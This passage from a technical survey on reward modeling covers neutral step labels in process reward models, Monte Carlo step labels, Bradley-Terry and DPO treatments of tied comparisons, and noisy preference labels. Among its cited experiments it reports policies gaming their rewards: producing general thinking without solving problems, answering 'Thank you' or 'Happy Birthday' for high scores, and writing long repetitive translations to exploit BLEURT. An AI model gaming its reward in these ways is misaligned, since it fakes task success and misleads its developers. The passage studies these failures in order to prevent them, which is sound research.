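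The value of v also affects how much risk the policy takes. If an attempt at the next real step has a probability q of being wrong, its expected reward is 1 − 2q. Looking only at that step, a neutral remark pays better whenever

q > (1 − v) / 2

If the reward v for a neutral remark is 1, the remark is the better choice whenever the attempt might be wrong. If v is 0, the remark is better when the attempt is more likely to be wrong than right, and the same threshold applies when a system gets 0 for saying that it doesn't know. If v is −1, the policy should always make the attempt, even if it is almost certain to fail. A small penalty such as −0.1 avoids both extremes, since ten remarks cancel out the reward for one useful step.

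Coding neutral as 0 also works less well with a learned reward model, which usually spreads probability across labels. The second step of solution X has a 20 percent chance of being positive and a 5 percent chance of being negative, so its expected reward is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. Ten such steps would have a total expected reward of 1.5, more than the reward of 1 for a single step that is certain to be positive.

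Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, observed a policy exploiting summed rewards. They trained a reward model on PRM800K as a two-way classifier, with no separate neutral class, and used its step scores to train language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. One solution from training began with three steps of general thinking, followed by six steps of actual work, some of them wrong. The algorithm credited each step with its own score plus all later scores, which gave the thinking steps 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82 and all six working steps negative values. The update therefore made thinking steps more likely and working steps less likely, and the policy learned to produce general thinking without solving the problem. Cheng and colleagues don't call the thinking steps neutral, but they resemble the reasonable, unproductive steps that stalled the first phase of PRM800K.

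Training with summed rewards collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the policy's average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to around 30 percent.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. If w is the worst step of an n-step solution and r is a step's score, the credit for step t is

G(t) = min(r(t), …, r(n)) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

Steps up to the worst one share responsibility for it, and later steps get neither credit nor blame. To avoid rewriting the algorithm, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight and then add the results as usual:

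weight of step i = e^(−r(i)/T) / Σ e^(−r(j)/T)

The denominator sums over all steps. At their setting of T = 0.1, scores of 0.9, −0.5 and 0.8 put almost all the weight on the second step. In an earlier blog post, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explained that they preferred the minimum to the product because the product cannot handle negative scores and shrinks toward 0 when a solution has many steps.

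With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 updates. The best saved version of the policy averaged 49.3 percent, compared with 48.3 percent for a policy trained only on whether its final answers were correct. But by update 270 the policy was exploiting the reward model in another way. It answered with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and the reward model gave these answers high scores. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model reading from left to right, so that its score for a harmless opening can't reflect the lack of a solution after it.

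The last row of the table above shows why using the minimum does not prevent this problem. If neutral steps score 1, a text containing only harmless remarks gets the same minimum as a complete, correct solution. Setting v to 0 would separate the two, but a single harmless remark would then reduce a correct solution's minimum from 1 to 0. Cheng and colleagues instead added a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems. In that experiment, the policy no longer collapsed, and its average accuracy rose to 53.3 percent.

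Cheng and colleagues' other training failures also involved the number and content of steps. The algorithm compares each solution's reward with a baseline, or typical reward. One way of calculating this baseline penalized solutions with more steps, and the policy learned to write its whole solution as a single, extremely long step. In another run, with the step rewards doubled, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that still had correct final answers, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reward models should judge the quality of such patterns as well as the correctness of steps. A "correct, but no progress" label would provide part of that information, which a two-way classifier cannot represent.

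### Neutral labels in later reward models

Developers who reuse PRM800K often need only two classes. The Qwen team trained a baseline on PRM800K for *ProcessBench*, a test in which a model must find the first mistake in a solution, and counted neutral steps as positive. This suits the test, since a useless remark is not a mistake. Lightman and colleagues also dropped the neutral class when they used their large reward model to label data for smaller ones. They counted a step as incorrect if its probability of being negative was above 20 percent, and as correct otherwise. Under that rule, all six steps in the example of X and Y are correct.

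Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained the reward model in *PSPO* on all three classes of label, using problems that involve reasoning about quantities. Their labelers marked a step neutral if it was correct but did not help reach the conclusion, and negative if it was wrong or irrelevant. About 10 percent of the labels were neutral. Li and colleagues duplicated the neutral and negative examples to balance the classes, which raised the neutral share of the training data to 25 percent.

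The policy's reward, however, used only the probability of the positive class. A step given a probability of 1 of being neutral therefore earns 0, the same as a step given a probability of 1 of being wrong, even though the reward model can distinguish them. The duplicated examples may lower rewards further, because a classifier trained on too many neutral steps tends to predict neutral too often.

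Li and colleagues were concerned about the length of solutions. If the reward is the product of the step scores, five steps at 0.9 earn 0.59 and ten earn 0.35, so the policy learns to write fewer steps. They removed this bias by taking the t-th root of the product for a solution with t steps. They then multiplied the result by a curve based on how long they thought a good solution should be:

multiplier = C × (k/λ) × (t/λ)^(k−1) × e^(−(t/λ)^k)

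With Li and colleagues' settings (C = 10.735, k = 1.5 and λ = 8), the multiplier is about 0.68 for one step, peaks at about 1 for four steps and falls to 0.56 for ten. The average solution grew from 2.6 to 3.1 steps. This rule limits padding without identifying it, but it also penalizes long solutions in which every step is necessary. Li and colleagues varied the length rule in their experiments but not the treatment of neutral steps, so the results don't show whether a higher reward for neutral steps would have helped.

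### Labels from sampled continuations

Because human step labels are expensive, many developers estimate step labels automatically. In *Monte Carlo estimation*, a model continues the solution several times from a given step, and a program counts how many continuations reach the correct final answer. If c of K continuations do, the soft target for the step is c/K. The hard target is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

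These labels have no neutral class. A step is neutral if the success rate hardly changes from the step before, so a neutral step doesn't necessarily get a middle value, and a middle value doesn't mean that a step is neutral. Suppose 6 of 8 continuations succeed before a useless remark. About 6 of 8 should also succeed after it, so its soft target is about 0.75. In a harder problem, the same remark might get 0.1. If a policy received the changes in success rate as its rewards, they would add up to the final rate minus the initial one, and padding would get no reward.

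*MM-PRM* (2025) compares soft and hard targets on mathematics problems that include images. It generated about 747,000 step labels from 10,000 problems, then tested its reward models by having them select the best of 16 solutions to each of 500 other problems. The policy's accuracy without selection was 33.9 percent.

| How step scores become a solution score | Soft targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|
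| Minimum | 37.4% | 36.8% |
| Average | 43.0% | 34.4% |
| Sum of log probabilities (ranks like the product) | 42.0% | 36.0% |
| Maximum | 43.4% | 35.6% |

Soft targets did better under every rule, but the advantage was 8.6 percentage points with the average and only 0.6 points, or three problems, with the minimum. The hard labelling rule in this comparison was also very lenient, because it gave the same label to a step from which almost every continuation failed and one from which all of them succeeded. A stricter threshold might have done better. A solution's best step was as good a guide as its average step, which suggests that the soft scores partly reflect how promising the whole attempt looks, and not only whether a particular step is correct.

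*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K. The two agreed on only 61 to 67 percent of steps, depending on which model wrote the continuations. The Monte Carlo labels erred in both directions. A mistaken step can get a positive label if a strong model corrects the mistake later, and a correct step can get a negative label if every continuation goes wrong afterward. Larger models did not reliably produce better labels, probably because they are also better at recovering from mistakes.

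To reduce the first kind of error, Xie and colleagues had a language model check whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step. If it did, they stopped counting it as a success for that step. For labels based on one general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model, agreement with the human labels rose from 61.0 to 68.2 percent, or to 71.0 percent when a larger model did the checking.

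They then trained a reward model on the corrected labels and used it to revise them. If its score r for a step differed from the current label y by more than a threshold δ, r replaced y as the target for the next round of training. With δ at 0.5, for example, a label of 1 and a score of 0.3 would produce a new target of 0.3. This middle value reflects the reward model's uncertainty, whereas a Monte Carlo value of 0.3 is a success rate and a human neutral label usually indicates a lack of progress. The method assumes that the reward model is more likely to be right than the label when the two differ widely. If the model consistently misjudges some kind of step, it can overwrite correct labels.

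In their experiments, the average score on *ProcessBench*, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, rose from 30.4 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 after the first correction and 57.4 after both. The gain was smaller for choosing the best of eight solutions, where average accuracy rose from 71.5 to 75.9 percent. Taking the most common answer reached 75.8 percent.

### Credit for plausible mistakes

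Counting neutral steps as positive may worsen reward models' tendency to accept wrong steps that look reasonable. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found that a widely used Qwen model accepted 95 percent of correct steps but also 69 percent of incorrect ones. They attribute this partly to unbalanced data. In PRM800K, 73 percent of steps are correct, although only 14 percent of solutions are. Another reward model, GenPRM, accepted only 26 percent of incorrect steps but rejected almost half of the correct ones.

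Agrawal and colleagues argue that accepting a mistake does more harm than rejecting a correct step. Suppose a reward model either accepts or rejects a whole solution, and best-of-N selection picks one of the accepted solutions. Let p be the share of solutions that are correct, α the share of incorrect solutions that the reward model accepts, and β the share of correct solutions that it rejects. As N grows, there will almost always be an accepted solution to choose, and the probability that it is correct approaches

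p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

If 30 percent of solutions are correct and the reward model accepts all of them plus 20 percent of the incorrect ones, accuracy cannot exceed about 68 percent, however many solutions the generator writes. If the reward model accepts no incorrect solutions, accuracy approaches 100 percent as the generator writes more, even when the reward model rejects many correct ones.

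Agrawal and colleagues conclude that rejecting correct solutions only slows the search, but their formula supports this only when α is 0. If the reward model in the example also rejects 30 percent of correct solutions, the limit falls from 68 to 60 percent. The limit also depends on treating the reward model's output as a yes or no. A reward model with graded scores can keep improving its choice as N grows if its highest scores are especially reliable.

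The argument still gives a reason to treat some neutral steps with caution. Counting a subtly misleading step as positive trains the reward model to accept the kind of step it already wrongly accepts. If a harmless restatement counts as negative, the model is trained to reject correct work, which also does harm as long as it still accepts some mistakes.

Developers can avoid the choice by comparing steps. Agrawal and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry loss to pairs of possible next steps, one better and one worse, continuing the same partial solution. They formed about 26,000 pairs from the positive, negative and neutral labels in PRM800K. With such pairs, a developer can rank a neutral step above a mistake and below a useful step without giving it a fixed value.

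To get more pairs, Agrawal and colleagues took a later step from the same solution and treated it as a wrong continuation at the current point. For example, writing down the final root of a quadratic equation before simplifying the equation may be correct, but it comes too early. This produced about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. But if the current step is only a neutral remark and the later one makes real progress, the pair trains the reward model to score the remark higher. They also discarded pairs in which the reward model already scored the wrong step higher, because they considered these too difficult to learn from reliably. Those pairs include some of the mistakes the method was meant to correct.

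After the new training, the Qwen model accepted 47 percent of the incorrect steps on PRMBench, a test of step-level judgments, down from 69 percent. It also rejected more of the correct steps, with the share rising from about 4 to 13 percent. The combined scores on ProcessBench changed little, rising from 81.8 to 82.4 on grade-school problems and falling from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems. When Agrawal and colleagues used the reward models to train a small policy, it reached 42.5 percent accuracy on grade-school problems with the new model, compared with 31.2 percent with the original. On two harder benchmarks, accuracy was slightly lower with the new model, at 5.9 percent instead of 6.3 and 4.0 percent instead of 5.0.

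## Training on tied comparisons

Suppose a labeler marks two answers about a wine stain, A and B, as tied, and the reward model currently scores A above B by d. The developer can discard the comparison, record a winner anyway, set the target to 0.5, or use a formula that gives ties their own probability. Training decreases d when the derivative of the loss with respect to d is positive and increases d when it is negative.

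A discarded tie adds no loss, so its derivative is 0 for every value of d, the gap between the two scores. The tie therefore does nothing to bring the scores closer, and the other comparisons determine d. Meta discarded pairs of similar responses for Llama 3.

If the developer records A as the winner of a tie, the usual loss for a win, −log σ(d), has the derivative −σ(−d). This is always negative, so training widens A's lead, d, whatever its size. Picking the winner by coin flip removes the bias but adds noise. The derivative is then −σ(−d) half the time and σ(d) the other half, which averages to σ(d) − 0.5.

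Christiano and colleagues gave ties a target of 0.5, which makes the loss the average of the losses for a win by A and a win by B. Picking a winner at random gives the same loss on average, but adds noise. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap d is σ(d) − 0.5, which is 0 at a gap of 0, 0.23 at a gap of 1 and 0.45 at a gap of 3. Training on a tie therefore moves the two scores closer together, whichever is higher, and the size of the gradient never exceeds 0.5.

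Even so, the Bradley-Terry model has no outcome called a tie, so it cannot predict how often people will call two answers equal.

### Two models that give ties a probability

In 1967, the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published a model of paired comparisons with ties as a third outcome, and Roger Davidson published another in 1970. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the two models to direct preference optimization (DPO) as DPO-RK and DPO-D.

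Rao and Kupper started from the limits of perception. Suppose that the labeler's impression of the gap is d plus a random error, and that the error follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve for which σ gives the cumulative probability. A labeler who picks A whenever the impression is positive then does so with probability σ(d), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Rao and Kupper added a threshold α. The labeler picks A only if the impression is above α, picks B only if it is below −α, and otherwise notices no difference and calls a tie:

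P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = 1 − σ(d − α) − σ(−d − α) = (ν² − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α), where ν = e^α

Davidson started from the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. If an answer's strength is e raised to the power of its score, the axiom requires the odds of A winning rather than B to equal the ratio of their strengths, or e^d for a score gap of d. The Rao-Kupper model violates the axiom because its threshold turns a larger share of the weaker answer's wins into ties. At a score gap of 1, the axiom gives odds of 2.72 to 1, but the model with ν at 3 gives 4.35 to 1.

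Davidson kept the axiom and added a second requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product). The two requirements give

P(B wins) = e^(−d) × P(A wins)

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) × P(A wins)

and since the three probabilities must add up to 1,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2))

In both models, a larger ν means more ties. Rao-Kupper reduces to Bradley-Terry when ν is 1, and Davidson does when ν is 0. Chen and colleagues assumed that people call equally good answers a tie half the time, which makes ν equal to 3 in Rao-Kupper and 1 in Davidson. The table gives the probabilities for these values.

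| Gap d | Bradley-Terry: win, loss | Rao-Kupper: win, tie, loss | Davidson: win, tie, loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.48, 0.42, 0.11 | 0.39, 0.47, 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 | 0.67, 0.30, 0.03 |

When ν is 1, Davidson's win probability simplifies to σ(d/2) squared. The labeler behaves like two independent Bradley-Terry voters who each see half the gap, and a tie means they disagree. This helps explain why ties remain common in the Davidson column at a gap of 3.

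The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability of whatever the labeler chose. For Rao-Kupper, its derivative is −σ(α − d) when A wins and σ(α + d) − σ(α − d) for a tie. For Davidson, the two derivatives are −w and ½ − w, where

w = (e^(−d) + ν e^(−d/2)) / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2))

The next table compares the derivatives.

| Label and treatment | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
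| Tie, discarded | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tie, recorded as a win for A | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.05 |
| Tie, target of 0.5 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Tie, Rao-Kupper | 0 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Tie, Davidson | 0 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Real win for A, Bradley-Terry | −0.50 | −0.27 | −0.05 |
| Real win for A, Rao-Kupper | −0.75 | −0.52 | −0.13 |
| Real win for A, Davidson | −0.50 | −0.38 | −0.18 |

Rao-Kupper pulls the scores of tied answers together about twice as hard as the 0.5 target does when the gap between them is 3. This is because its tie loss includes the full loss for a win by A and the full loss for a win by B, while the 0.5 target includes half of each. Davidson pulls less hard than the 0.5 target. When one answer wins, both Rao-Kupper and Davidson keep widening the gap for longer than Bradley-Terry does, because a gap of 1 still leaves a large chance of a tie.

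### How ties distort the other gaps

The treatment of ties also affects how well a reward model measures the gaps between unequal answers. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out the distortion for labelers who follow the Rao-Kupper model but have no tie button, and who therefore pick a winner at random when they see no difference. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly with the Bradley-Terry formula learns the gap

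d + log[ (2ν + (1 + ν²) e^(−d)) / (1 + ν² + 2ν e^(−d)) ]

The logarithm always has the opposite sign to d, so the learned gap is too small. The error is at most log((1 + ν²)/2ν), which is 0.51 when ν is 3. Training on ties with a target of 0.5 produces the same error, because it also counts each tie as half a win for each answer.

Discarding ties can instead exaggerate gaps. If people tie as Rao and Kupper assumed, the odds among the remaining comparisons are 4.35 to 1 at a true gap of 1, so the model learns a gap of log 4.35, or 1.47. If people tie as Davidson assumed, discarding ties causes no distortion, because under the choice axiom the odds among decided comparisons are e^d, where d is the true gap. The table gives the learned gap for a true gap of 1, with unlimited data.

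| How people tie | Ties discarded | Target of 0.5, or random winners |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper, ν = 3 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

None of these errors changes which answer scores higher, but they matter because training balances the score against a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the reference model. Halving every gap, as in the bottom right cell, has the same effect as doubling β. A developer who always tunes β by trial and error will correct for much of this without noticing.

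Liu and colleagues also proposed a correction for existing datasets without ties. At each training step, their algorithm treats the reward model's current gap as the shrunken one, solves the equation for the true gap and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. Taken literally, this seems to shrink the gap twice, because the loss pulls its input toward the shrunken value and the reward model's own gap is smaller than that input. For a true gap of 1 and ν at 3, the reward model would settle at a gap of about 0.58.

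The correction nevertheless helped in their tests. With ν at 5, a very small model's accuracy at predicting human choices rose from 53.3 to 60.4 percent. A larger model's answers beat those of ordinary DPO in 55.8 percent of decided comparisons when one language model was the judge, and in 53.7 percent when another was. The gains may come from a change in the strength of the training signal rather than from more accurate gaps.

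### Tied translations and summaries

Chen and colleagues tested their methods on translation and summarization. For translation, a 7-billion-parameter model translated each sentence 32 times, and an automatic metric called BLEURT scored each version against a reference translation. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, so half of the training pairs were ties. Chinese to English had about 16,000 pairs of each kind, and French to English had about 800.

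Researchers first trained a DPO model on all the human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. For each post, they then treated the pair of summaries that the model scored closest together as a tie, which made about 15 percent of the pairs ties. To check these labels, they reversed the winner in every tied pair and trained ordinary DPO again. The model's summaries beat human-written ones 58.6 percent of the time with the original winners and 60.9 percent with the reversed ones, so the recorded winners in the tied pairs carried little useful information.

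Chen and colleagues compared ordinary DPO without the ties, ordinary DPO with each tie recorded as a win for the slightly better output, and the two tie-aware methods. They varied β for each method and used the KL divergence to measure how far the policy had drifted from its starting point. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more probable the trained policy makes its own outputs than the starting policy does. The table gives each method's best score and the smallest drift at which it reached that score.

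| Training | Chinese–English quality (BLEURT) | Drift | Summaries that beat human ones | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, ties discarded | 67.1 | 29.0 | 71.5% | 57.1 |
| DPO, ties recorded as wins | 66.6 | 18.2 | 69.5% | 70.7 |
| DPO-RK | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| DPO-D | 67.1 | 13.3 | 71.5% | 54.1 |

The translation column leaves out one run of ordinary DPO that scored 67.7 by exploiting BLEURT. Its translations were three times as long as the references and full of repetition, and its drift was 174. That run shows why a developer might want a policy to stay close to its starting point.

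Recording ties as wins lowered the best score on both tasks. On translation, the tie-aware methods avoided this drop and drifted less than half as far as DPO without ties. The summarization results are less clear, since DPO-RK's best score is below even that of ordinary DPO with ties. But a program judged only 256 summaries for each setting, so each percentage is uncertain by about 3 points. The tie-aware methods also did better at equal drift. At a drift of about 6, for example, DPO without ties won 59.0 percent of comparisons, DPO-RK 65.6 percent and DPO-D 64.8 percent.

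The tie-aware methods showed no clear advantage in French-to-English translation. All four methods reached BLEURT scores between 76.4 and 76.6, and DPO without ties scored slightly higher than both tie-aware methods on a second metric, COMET. Several DPO-RK runs produced translations about 50 percent longer than the references.

Chen and colleagues did not try a target of 0.5 for ties, so their results don't show whether a new probability model is better than this simplest correction. They also did not train DPO-RK on clear pairs alone. Some of its benefit may come from the threshold α rather than from the ties, because α also acts like a required winning margin in the loss for clear pairs.

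### Why ties keep a policy near its starting point

Chen and colleagues explain the smaller drift with an equation for the ideal DPO policy. If people prefer A to B with probability γ, the ideal policy satisfies

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × [γ / (1 − γ)]^(1/β)

where π* is the policy's probability of producing an answer and π_ref is the reference model's. Suppose β is 0.1. If 60 percent of people prefer A, the last factor is 1.5 to the tenth power, so the policy should raise the odds of A over B about 58 times. For a true tie, γ is 0.5 and the factor is 1. The policy should then leave the odds exactly where the reference model had them, and in the translation data this applied to half of all pairs.

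In DPO, the gap between two responses' implicit rewards starts at 0, so a tied pair trained with Rao-Kupper, Davidson or a 0.5 target contributes no gradient until training on other pairs has changed the policy. If the policy learns from clear pairs to favor longer translations, for example, the gap on a tied pair of unequal length will grow, and the gradient from that pair will then act to shrink it.

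Recording a tie as a win pushes the policy toward an arbitrary one of the two responses from the start of training. In the translation experiment, these effects mostly canceled out, and ordinary DPO hardly widened the gaps on tied pairs. Including the ties kept the policy closer to its starting point, but it also learned less from the clear pairs, widening their gaps much less than it did without the ties.

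Chen and colleagues then measured the gaps on about 4,000 new clear pairs and 4,000 new ties. The table gives the results for β = 0.1. A wide spread on ties means the policy strongly favors one of two equally good translations.

| Training | Clear pairs: mean gap ± spread | Ties: mean gap ± spread |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ties discarded | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, ties recorded as wins | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
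| DPO-RK | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO-D | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The policy trained without ties gave most tied pairs implied probabilities close to 0 or 1. When Chen and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper formula to sort the new pairs into wins and ties, the gaps from this policy correctly identified 87 percent of the clear pairs but only 33 percent of the ties. With DPO-RK, the figures were 75 and 72 percent. These results are the experiment's strongest evidence against discarding ties, because they show that the policy did not learn from the clear pairs to treat similar translations alike.

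### When language models label the ties

Neither Chen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues had ties labeled by people. Liu and colleagues gave the lack of such datasets and the cost of making one as their main limitation. They used two language models to judge whether the answers in each pair of a public Anthropic dataset were equally good. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 labeled 847 as ties (about 0.5 percent) and Qwen2 labeled 3,553 (about 2 percent). In public arenas, 30 to 40 percent of comparisons end in draws, so the models' standard for a tie was probably much stricter than that of human users.

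The full dataset had too few ties to show more than a slight effect, so Liu and colleagues built smaller training sets with different proportions of ties. They trained two copies of a 2.8-billion-parameter model on each set, one with ordinary DPO and one with the Rao-Kupper loss at ν = 5. One language model labeled the ties and another judged the two copies' answers. As the proportion of ties rose, the Rao-Kupper copy won more often. With Llama 3 as labeler and Qwen2 as judge, it won more than half of the comparisons whenever ties made up over 20 percent of the data. It did slightly worse with the roles reversed, which Liu and colleagues attribute to Qwen2 labeling too many pairs as ties.

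The tie-aware copy had its clearest advantage when the training set contained only ties. This result is weak evidence about what a model can learn from ties. Every gap starts at 0, where the derivative of the tie loss is zero, so the tie-aware copy should have stayed almost unchanged. Ordinary DPO, meanwhile, trained on the recorded winner of every near-equal pair, though those winners were doubtful. The comparison therefore confirms that recording ties as wins does harm.

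Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true rewards and generated the labels from the Rao-Kupper model. The tie-aware reward model measured gaps more accurately than the Bradley-Terry one, and its advantage grew from 0.021 when ν was 2 to 0.035 when ν was 10. Their equation predicts this, but the result was almost guaranteed because they assumed that the Rao-Kupper model was correct.

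### Simulated labelers in robot tasks

Programs that imitate labelers let researchers change one labeling habit at a time. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built several for simulated robots that had to walk, press a button or sweep an object into a hole. Each program compared two short clips and had access to their true rewards. The "oracle" always picked the clip with the higher reward, however small the difference. The "equal" labeler gave a target of 0.5 when the rewards were close, and the "skip" labeler discarded the pair when both clips were poor. Others answered wrongly 10 percent of the time or chose at random according to Bradley-Terry probabilities.

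The thresholds rose as the policy improved. If the policy averaged 50 points per clip, the "equal" labeler called a tie when the clips differed by less than 5 points, and the "skip" labeler discarded pairs in which neither clip reached 5.

On the four-legged robot, one of the harder tasks, both labelers produced better policies than the oracle, even though the oracle's labels are always correct and contain more information about small differences. A likely reason is that a win by 50.1 points to 50.0 trains the Bradley-Terry model in the same way as a clear win. On the easier tasks, the difference between these labelers mattered less, whereas wrong labels often hurt performance badly.

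Lee and colleagues also examined which pairs a training program should send to the labeler. When they chose the pairs for which the reward models' predictions were least certain, the "equal" labeler marked more ties than when they chose pairs at random, but the resulting policies were still better with the same 2,000 questions. A tie can evidently be worth a question when the reward model did not predict it. With the labeler that made mistakes, Christiano and colleagues' allowance for 10 percent random answers helped only marginally.

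The "skip" result doesn't support discarding ties in general, because that labeler discarded pairs in which both clips were bad and kept close comparisons between good clips. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) later reused the labelers' names, but its "skip" labeler discarded a random 10 percent of pairs, which measures only the effect of having less data. Neither version behaves like a person who skips a question because they don't know the answer.

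### How benchmarks score equal answers

Most tests of reward models contain only pairs with a clear winner, so they don't measure whether a model scores equally good answers alike. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) included 102 prompts with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", among the 1,865 prompts in *RewardBench 2*. The score for this ties subset depends on whether every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

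Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" 4 and 3 points, and the wrong answer "brown" 1 point. It passes both checks, because both correct answers outscore the wrong one and the 1-point gap between them is smaller than the 2-point gap between "green" and "brown". With scores of 6, 2 and 1, it passes the first check but fails the second, because those gaps are now 4 points and 1 point. Training a policy on those scores would do more to make it always say "red" than to stop it from saying "brown". Because the second check compares two gaps, multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the result, and a reward model can pass without giving equally good answers exactly equal scores.

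Among the leading models that Malik and colleagues tested in 2025, those with higher overall scores did not always score higher on ties. The model with the highest average, 84.1, scored 81.2 on ties, while two models with averages of 82.1 and 80.5 each scored about 90. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model used as a judge, averaged 75.4 but scored 67.2 on ties.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own Bradley-Terry reward models on two collections of comparisons, in which every pair had a winner. A model based on Qwen scored 62.4 on ties after training on the first collection, 56.0 after training on the second and 87.6 after training on both. Models based on Llama and trained on both collections scored 76.4 at 8 billion parameters and 88.3 at 70 billion. A reward model can therefore learn to give equally good answers fairly similar scores without training on labeled ties, at least for short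 factual questions. The test prompts do not cover pairs of long answers that differ in style but that people find equally useful. Such answers differ in more features that could accidentally affect their scores.

Ties also occur in the reward models' own output, because a language model that rates answers from 1 to 10 often gives several the same rating. In the benchmark's other subsets, where one of four answers is correct, Malik and colleagues gave half credit when the correct answer shared first place with one other, a third when it shared with two, and a quarter when all four tied. Picking at random among the tied answers would earn the same on average.

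Later papers differ on whether to include the ties subset. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes it, while *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops it as unsuited to the paper's evaluation method and uses the other 1,763 prompts. The subset contains about 5 percent of the prompts but accounts for a sixth of the benchmark's average score, so averages with and without it are not comparable.

### Whether to keep the ties

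Discarding ties is clearly better than recording them as wins. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, discarding gave higher peak scores on all three tasks. It also needs no extra parameter and protects the reward model from tie clicks that mean "I don't know". These clicks do the most damage under Rao-Kupper, which pulls two responses' scores together most strongly when they are far apart. Rao-Kupper is therefore suitable only if labelers have a separate skip button and use it.

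Rao and Kupper originally objected that a model without ties leaves out part of what people have said. How much information is lost depends on the pair. A tie between two answers with almost the same wording adds little, because the reward model would have scored them alike anyway. A tie between a short answer and a long one, or between a plain answer and a hedged one, is evidence that the difference in style deserves no reward. If the developer discards those ties, the reward model is trained only on comparisons in which the longer or plainer answer won or lost, and it may overestimate how much style matters.

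The evidence for this benefit comes mainly from translation experiments, where an automatic metric defined the ties. In those experiments, tie-aware training kept the gaps on equal outputs small and the policy close to its starting point without lowering quality. A developer might also keep the policy somewhat closer to its starting point by discarding the ties and raising β. On Chinese to English, raising β from 0.7 to 1.55 reduced the drift of ordinary DPO from 44 to 29 while BLEURT rose from 66.7 to 67.1. Chen and colleagues did not test higher values there. On summaries, where they did reach very small drifts, raising β lowered quality more for ordinary DPO than for the tie-aware methods.

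A 0.5 target is the easiest way for a developer to use ties that are already reliable, since it requires no change to the model. Rao-Kupper or Davidson becomes worth the extra parameter, ν, when the reward model must also predict ties or measure gaps accurately. The developer can then estimate ν from the data instead of assuming, as Chen and colleagues did, that people call equally good answers a tie half the time. If labelers tie 80 percent of equally good pairs, ν should be 9 for Rao-Kupper and 4 for Davidson.

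## Using weak and doubtful preferences

A "slightly better" label can reflect either a small preference or a labeling error. Suppose a labeler compares two answers about caring for a wool sweater and marks A slightly better than B. A may give the same advice in a clearer order, or the labeler may have missed the hot dryer in A's last line, which makes B far better. The stored comparison looks the same in both cases. If the developer asked a hundred more people, about 60 might choose A in the first case and only five in the second, but most datasets contain a single judgment per pair. A small preference should produce a small score gap in A's favor, while an error should produce a gap in B's favor or none.

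Weak and doubtful preferences are common. During data collection for *Llama 2*, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" ratings grew as Meta's chat model improved, presumably because good answers are harder to tell apart. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies in which 20 to 40 percent of preference labels were incorrect or ambiguous, whether people or language models did the labeling. The causes that *RE-PO* lists include plain mistakes, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and low effort.

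### What one click does to the gap

Let d again be A's score minus B's. An ordinary win for A pulls d upward with strength σ(−d), which never reaches 0.

A soft label t changes the pull on the gap d to t − σ(d). If t is 0.7, the pull reaches zero when the gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. That gap is correct if 70 percent of people would choose A.

*Label smoothing* treats all labels as equally doubtful and gives every comparison the same soft label, 1 − α. The pull is then σ(−d) − α, so the gap stops growing at 2.20 when α is 0.1. Smoothing keeps the model from becoming overconfident, but it doesn't undo the effect of wrong labels. If 80 percent of people prefer A in a certain kind of pair and accidents reverse 10 percent of the labels, A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of the recorded comparisons. Training with the ordinary loss then gives a gap of 1.05 instead of 1.39, and smoothing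 with α at 0.1 reduces it further, to 0.81.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that corrects for reversed labels. If accidents reverse a share ε of all labels, the loss for a click on A is

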